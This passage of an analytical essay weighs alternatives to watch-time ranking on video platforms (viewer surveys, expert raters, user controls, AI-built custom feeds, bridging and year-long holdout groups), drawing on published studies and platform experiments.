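| The platform's own expression, as in *Anderson* | Stronger | Fails |
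| Arranging other people's posts, as in *M.P.* | Possible | Succeeds |
| A response to users' behaviour and nothing else | Left open in *Moody* | Courts may differ |
| A design feature separate from content, as in Los Angeles | Fails | Fails |

A company that tells a court its ranking expresses its own judgement can't easily tell its critics that viewers are morally responsible for the results. If it tells the court that the ranking only responds to viewers, it weakens its claim that the ranking is speech.

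Even if the First Amendment protects YouTube's recommendations as speech, that doesn't justify choosing them to maximise engagement. The amendment limits what the government may do to YouTube because of its recommendations, but it gives YouTube's viewers and engineers no reason to approve of them. Similarly, a newspaper has the right to print a horoscope that its editor thinks is nonsense, but readers may still think less of the editor for printing it.

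## What could replace watch time, and whose judgement would that impose?

A platform that gives up watch time has to rank videos by some other measure. It could survey viewers, pay trained raters, let people set their own preferences, or look for videos that please people who usually disagree. It could also run year-long experiments to find out whether its changes leave people better off. Most of these methods are already in use somewhere, usually alongside watch time. Each gives more power to somebody's judgement, so a defender of watch time can ask whether any of them is less paternalistic than a television scheduler.

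### Asking viewers about one video

YouTube bases valued watch time on item surveys and uses a model to predict how users who weren't surveyed would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. Likes and clicks come largely from a small number of very active users, but a platform can survey users at random.

Survey answers depend on how the question is asked. Workshop participants had often found that people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Because most people pick the top of any scale, YouTube at one point used a rating scale of mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

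Whoever writes the question therefore has some control over the result. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff can try out wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. In 2020 Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. That was probably a good result, but the people who answered hadn't been asked about misinformation.

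The predicted answers can be a poor guide to the real ones. If $p$ is the predicted answer and $a$ the real one, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation of 0.2 that one platform reported means that

$$E[a \mid p] = 0.2\,p.$$

A video whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average, in the top 2 or 3 percent, will on average get an answer only 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 66 percent of answers. This slightly understates how good the predictions are, because people answer inconsistently and no model could predict their answers perfectly. Some predictions also have a correlation above 0.2 with people's answers. But several platforms found that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others, so a ranking that works well for cat lovers may work badly for people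 looking for political news.

### Training a recommender on questionnaires

Kuaishou gets fewer than one questionnaire answer for every 10,000 views. If its engineers simply added these answers to the clicks and viewing times in the training data, the answers would have almost no effect on the model. In January 2026, Li and colleagues published a way to avoid this.

Li and colleagues' main model turns information about a viewer and a clip into a list of numbers, and uses the list to predict which of two clips the viewer would prefer, judging by behaviour. They add a small set of extra parameters using LoRA, a technique developed for language models, and a separate part of the system uses these parameters to predict questionnaire answers. Both parts can use all the numbers, but training on behaviour can't change the extra parameters, and training on questionnaire answers can't change the main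 model. The behavioural data therefore doesn't overwrite what the system learns from the few answers, and those answers don't destabilise the rest of the system.

Another step then moves the main model towards the questionnaire. It takes a clip that a viewer preferred, according to the questionnaire, and one that they liked less. If $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the main model's scores for the two clips, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the questionnaire predictor's scores, the penalty is

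$$-\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{y^+}{y^-} - \log\frac{s^+}{s^-}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the questionnaire predictor scores the preferred clip three times as high as the other. If the main model scores them equally, the penalty is 0.75. It falls to 0.69 if the main model also scores the preferred clip three times as high, and to 0.64 if it does so nine times as high. Training lowers the penalty, so the main model learns to favour clips that people say they like.

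The method still depends on engineers to choose how much this penalty counts relative to the one for mispredicting behaviour. Only the main model's score is used to rank clips for viewers.

Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service, using 5.1 percent of its main traffic.

| Change compared with the existing ranking | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
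| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Clips viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Clips forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The number of clips viewed rose by more than watch time, so people spent slightly less time on each clip, 0.07 percent less in one setting and 0.38 percent less in the other. The extra minutes therefore came from watching more clips, and the system wasn't just picking longer ones. Kuaishou has since put the system into regular use.

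Satisfaction and watch time rose together, so Kuaishou gave up nothing for this, and the test can't show what it would do if the two conflicted. Li and colleagues read the longer viewing as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is little evidence for that. They also used the same questionnaire to train the system and to measure satisfaction.

Li and colleagues wanted their question to capture how people feel about a clip while it is playing, in contrast to questionnaires about people's underlying values. Kuaishou's viewers supply the answers, but the company decides when to ask. Someone awake at two in the morning could truthfully tap "Satisfied" on twenty clips in a row and later regret staying up to watch them.

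### Can a predicted answer be gamed?

Goodhart's law applies to survey answers as well as to watch time. Creators can't easily target the survey, because they don't know who will receive it, though they could ask all their viewers for five stars. The model that predicts the missing answers is easier to target, because it relies partly on viewers' behaviour. If comments raise the predicted rating, creators have a reason to provoke comments.

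The predictions would drift from people's actual ratings even if every creator were honest, because a recommender that picks the highest of several hundred predictions will tend to pick videos that the model overrates. The platform can check for this by continuing to survey a random sample. If the model predicts an average of 4.6 stars for the videos it recommends and people give them 4.1, its predictions for those videos are half a star too high on average. If the gap widens from month to month, the predictions are becoming less useful as a measure.

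Such a check finds the model's mistakes but not the viewers', such as five honest stars for bad medical advice.

### Scores from raters and classifiers

For mistakes that viewers can't spot, platforms use scores that don't depend on who is watching. Facebook has paid professionals to rate whether posts inform, connect or entertain, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Workshop participants generally believed that using many such scores increases retention in the long run, just as demoting tabloid-style videos increased watch time on YouTube.

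A platform can also decide that engagement shouldn't count for some subjects. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms told the workshop that they also ranked political and health content differently from other content. Someone then has to decide which videos count as political, such as whether a video about school lunches does.

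Rater guidelines can build in a bias without mentioning taste or politics. In 2021 and 2022 the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, applied basic checks to Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts and links. Between 60 and 80 percent failed because the account was anonymous, the material was copied, the page belonged to a spam network or the post broke Facebook's rules. Few people would defend copied spam, but a check for anonymity also counts against a careful teacher who keeps her name off her channel.

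Trained people also disagree about how to apply a label. For Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, two researchers with long experience of political YouTube sorted channels by type. They compared their labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

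The researchers labelled a first batch, discussed every disagreement and revised their guidelines. Agreement (kappa) then rose from 0.56 to 0.95 for channels on the political right, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 for "alt-right" channels. If two experts working closely together disagree this often about a label with an established literature, thousands of raters will surely disagree about what is "misleading" or "low quality".

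High agreement among raters doesn't make a guideline fair either. If its author thinks a strong regional accent sounds unprofessional, well-trained raters will consistently mark down speakers who have one, and a classifier trained on their ratings will do the same for every video on the site. Workshop participants expected generative AI to make quality scoring cheaper and faster, which would also spread any such prejudice faster. But it could also make the prejudice easier to find, because an auditor could remove a sentence from the guidelines, score the same videos again and see which channels gain.

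### What viewers would endorse, and what experts approve

A platform that relies on raters is much more open to the charge of paternalism than one that relies on surveys, because it serves what somebody else approves rather than trying to serve what viewers endorse. How strong the charge is depends on what the raters are judging.

Expert scores are easiest to defend for facts and methods, and hardest for entertainment. A woman might watch welding videos to learn to weld without hurting herself. An expert who marks down a video for skipping the safety checks helps her do that. She would probably thank him, and she couldn't have spotted the missing steps herself because she is still learning them. But if he marks down prank videos she enjoys because he thinks she should watch something more improving, he is replacing her aims with his own.

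The charge doesn't apply at all when a platform demotes a false video about vaccines to protect people other than the viewer.

Recommending what people would endorse on reflection can also be paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a model of reflective and impulsive selves that treats the reflective self's wishes as the real ones. But a company can't observe that self, so it may substitute its own idea of a sensible person and claim, as paternalists do, that viewers would want the result if they thought about it. The best safeguard is to rely on what viewers say they want after they have thought about it.

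Surveys provide that safeguard only for people who answer them. Everyone else gets a prediction based on what similar people said. A man who likes to end the day with an hour of silly clips, and doesn't regret it, may get fewer of them because other men with his viewing history said they regretted it. He should be able to correct that guess about his wishes.

### Do the buttons work?

Viewers can correct such guesses with controls, from a "Not interested" button to a setting that blocks a topic. These controls are the least paternalistic alternative, but on most of the platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of people used any control other than following accounts. One platform had increased use of a control as much as tenfold by making it easier to find.

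Liu, Wu and Resnick ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022 to test whether YouTube's buttons change its recommendations. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the American political right, for up to 30 minutes per video. It then used one method 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a playing video.

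| What the account did | Change in unwanted videos on the homepage | Change beside a playing video |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed "Not interested" | −88% | −9% |
| Deleted watched videos from its history | −77% | −20% |
| Pressed "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Disliked videos it had watched | −45% | +24% |
| Watched neutral news instead | −38% | −1% |
| Opened recommended videos and disliked them | −30% | −17% |
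| Only refreshed the page | +32% | −2% |

"Not interested" worked well on the homepage, where it cut the share of unwanted videos from roughly three in ten to one in thirty. None of the changes in the suggestions beside a playing video was statistically significant. YouTube probably chooses those suggestions largely to match the video being watched, so a viewer who has cleared a topic from her homepage can still see it again after one click.

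"Don't recommend channel" stopped recommendations from the chosen channel, but other channels on the same topic often replaced it. In a survey by the same researchers, people who had used the buttons still rated this button the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for "Not interested". An estimated 94 percent of adult American users knew about the dislike button, which had little effect, while 44 percent had never heard of "Not interested".

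The automated accounts also never went back to the topic after pressing the button, as people often do, and 40 presses would be a lot of work for a person. Mozilla gave real users a similar button in a field study published in 2022, and the users it surveyed and interviewed generally found YouTube's own controls ineffective. Both results could be right, because a real person may press the button on Monday and watch a similar video on Tuesday, and a recommender that learns from viewing may give more weight to Tuesday's video. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes requiring platforms to honour the preferences that users state.

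Platforms also use one person's button presses to change what other people see. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislike, using posts that people had dismissed with the small cross in the corner. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent, and the prevalence of what Facebook calls viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. Relying on such signals gives a few frequent complainers a lot of influence, and some people report posts to silence an opponent. Some platforms limit how much these signals can count, or score users by how far they trust them, so the company decides whose feedback matters more.

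### Feeds that viewers describe in words

A button lets people reject a video but not explain what they would like instead. In 2024, the workshop's participants thought a language model could fix this by letting people describe the feed they want, but they doubted that people who rarely press a button would write a description.

YouTube is now trying this with custom feeds, announced in September 2026, which a language model builds from a typed request such as "evening wind down with long documentaries". *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the feature began to reach signed-in American viewers aged 13 and over on 22 October. People can keep three feeds, or eight if they pay for YouTube Premium, and a feed expires after 30 days without use. YouTube was still tracking the effect on creators' views and revenue.

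This is an improvement for someone whose habits differ from what she wants when she is calm. The guitar student who needs time to practise can ask for short lessons on one technique. She makes the request herself, so nobody is overruling her for her own good. If she ignores the feed she asked for at midnight and goes back to the ordinary homepage, that is also her decision.

But a request settles only part of the ranking. Thousands of videos may fit "guided meditations under 10 minutes", and the recommender still has to order them. If it orders them by expected watch time, it is still pursuing the old objective within a narrower list. Rijo notes that the feature also disappears if someone turns off their watch history. People therefore can't use requests to replace the record of their behaviour.

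YouTube also suggests requests, such as the "cozy pop girl feed" and "AI policy breakdowns under 15 mins" it offered Yildirim (2026), who describes them in *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*. Many people will tap a suggestion instead of writing their own request, so what looks like a stated preference will partly be YouTube's guess. On a help page for an earlier test version, YouTube describes the feed as a way to return to things people often watch, such as morning yoga. That sounds more like a saved search than a new objective for the recommender.

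Instagram's version shows how the company can limit what people can ask for. Since June 2026, users have been able to add or remove the interests that shape their main feed, the Reels feed of short videos and the Explore page, according to Ziyauddin (2026) in *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*. But they can't use these controls to see more from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Users had asked for more posts from friends in the surveys that the Federal Trade Commission cited against Meta.

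On 2 December 2026 Instagram also began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, the first part of a settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). An opt-out changes nothing for teenagers who don't use it, and Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests that most won't. Moehring and colleagues would instead give minors, by default, a recommender built for their long-term value, or one without personalisation if the platform doesn't know what that value is. This is paternalistic, but many people who object to paternalism towards adults accept it for children, as Mill did.

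### Approval from both sides

All of these methods rank a video by its value to one viewer or by its score on a general scale. Bridging instead favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose there are equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing viewers, and that 90 percent of the left-wing viewers and 30 percent of the right-wing viewers approve of one video about a strike, while 55 percent of each group approve of another. The first video ranks higher on average approval, by 60 percent to 55. The second ranks higher if each video is scored by its approval in the group that likes it less, by 55 percent to 30.

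The evidence comes from text. In 2020 Facebook found that comments which drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. Twitter used a similar method to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts, and in 2022 its researchers found that notes with support from both sides scored better for helpfulness and for correcting false information. But choosing a short factual note is much easier than choosing videos for an evening, and Moehring and colleagues found few real deployments beyond such notes.

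The method doesn't help rank most videos, such as those about baking sourdough, because left and right don't disagree about them. Where it does apply, it can demote an accurate video that one side dislikes and promote a falsehood that both sides like. It also disadvantages minorities. A video that explains a small religious group's customs to its own members may matter a great deal to them but not to the two large groups whose approval counts.

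Bridging aims to reduce conflict between people, not to improve the individual viewer, so it isn't paternalistic in the strict sense. But it does let other people's opinions affect what she sees, and somebody has to choose which divide to bridge. A ranking that bridges left and right will give different results from one that bridges young and old, or city and countryside, and the platform has to estimate which group each viewer belongs to.

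### Waiting a year

Moehring and colleagues define long-term value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and let each platform decide how to measure it. To keep platforms honest, they propose holdout groups. Each year, a platform would choose a new random group of users and freeze its design for them for at least twelve months, while everyone else received the year's changes. It would then publish how the groups compared on retention, surveys and measures of harm. The platform would be allowed, but not required, to give the frozen group changes meant purely to prevent immediate harm, such as protections for people at risk of suicide.

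A holdout measures the combined effect of all the changes a company made in a year, so it can't rank individual videos. If a hundred launches together leave people slightly less satisfied, it also can't show which launches were responsible. Its main use is to change incentives. A team that knows the public will see the result in twelve months has a reason to reject a change that increases watch time now but annoys people months later.

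A company could also cheat by no longer updating the models that serve the frozen group. That group's recommendations would slowly get worse, which would make the new version look better than it is. Moehring and colleagues want independent auditors to check for this.

Surveys can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a platform has a hundred users, and ninety rate it 4 out of 5 while ten rate it 1, for an average of 3.7. If changes to the platform drive away the ten unhappy users, the average rises to 4 although nobody is happier. The platform would have to report who left as well as how the remaining users rated it.

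The proposal is also vague about what counts as value. Moehring and colleagues write that engagement alone doesn't show that recommendations serve people's long-term interests, yet they list daily active use among the ways a platform might measure long-term value. A company could therefore satisfy the disclosure rule by publishing a retention figure, which is close to what platforms already pursue. They also suggest asking small groups of users to study the question of value at length and applying their conclusions to everybody, which would take the decision away from the company. A viewer who disagreed with the panel would still get recommendations based on its judgement, so she would need a way to opt out.

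Why not measure well-being directly, and keep whatever ranking makes people's lives go best? The effects are usually too small to see. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures, such as well-being or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5 percent threshold, an experiment needs about

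$$n = \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

completed surveys in each group. For an effect of 0.05, that is about 6,300. For an effect of 0.01, it is 157,000, and if only 2 percent of people respond, the platform would have to ask almost eight million people in each group. Only the largest platforms could do this, and they couldn't do it for every launch.

Asking users about specific experiences gives clearer results than asking about their general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 percent, but general well-being didn't measurably change. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers to teenagers but found it very difficult to raise well-being.

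A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average change of 0.05 standard deviations could mean a change of 0.5 for one in ten users and none for the rest. Singh and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021, describing a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average. Most viewers would hardly notice such a change, so it interferes with far fewer people than a new ranking for everyone. But it selects those people because of what they watch, using a definition of "unhealthy" that they didn't write.
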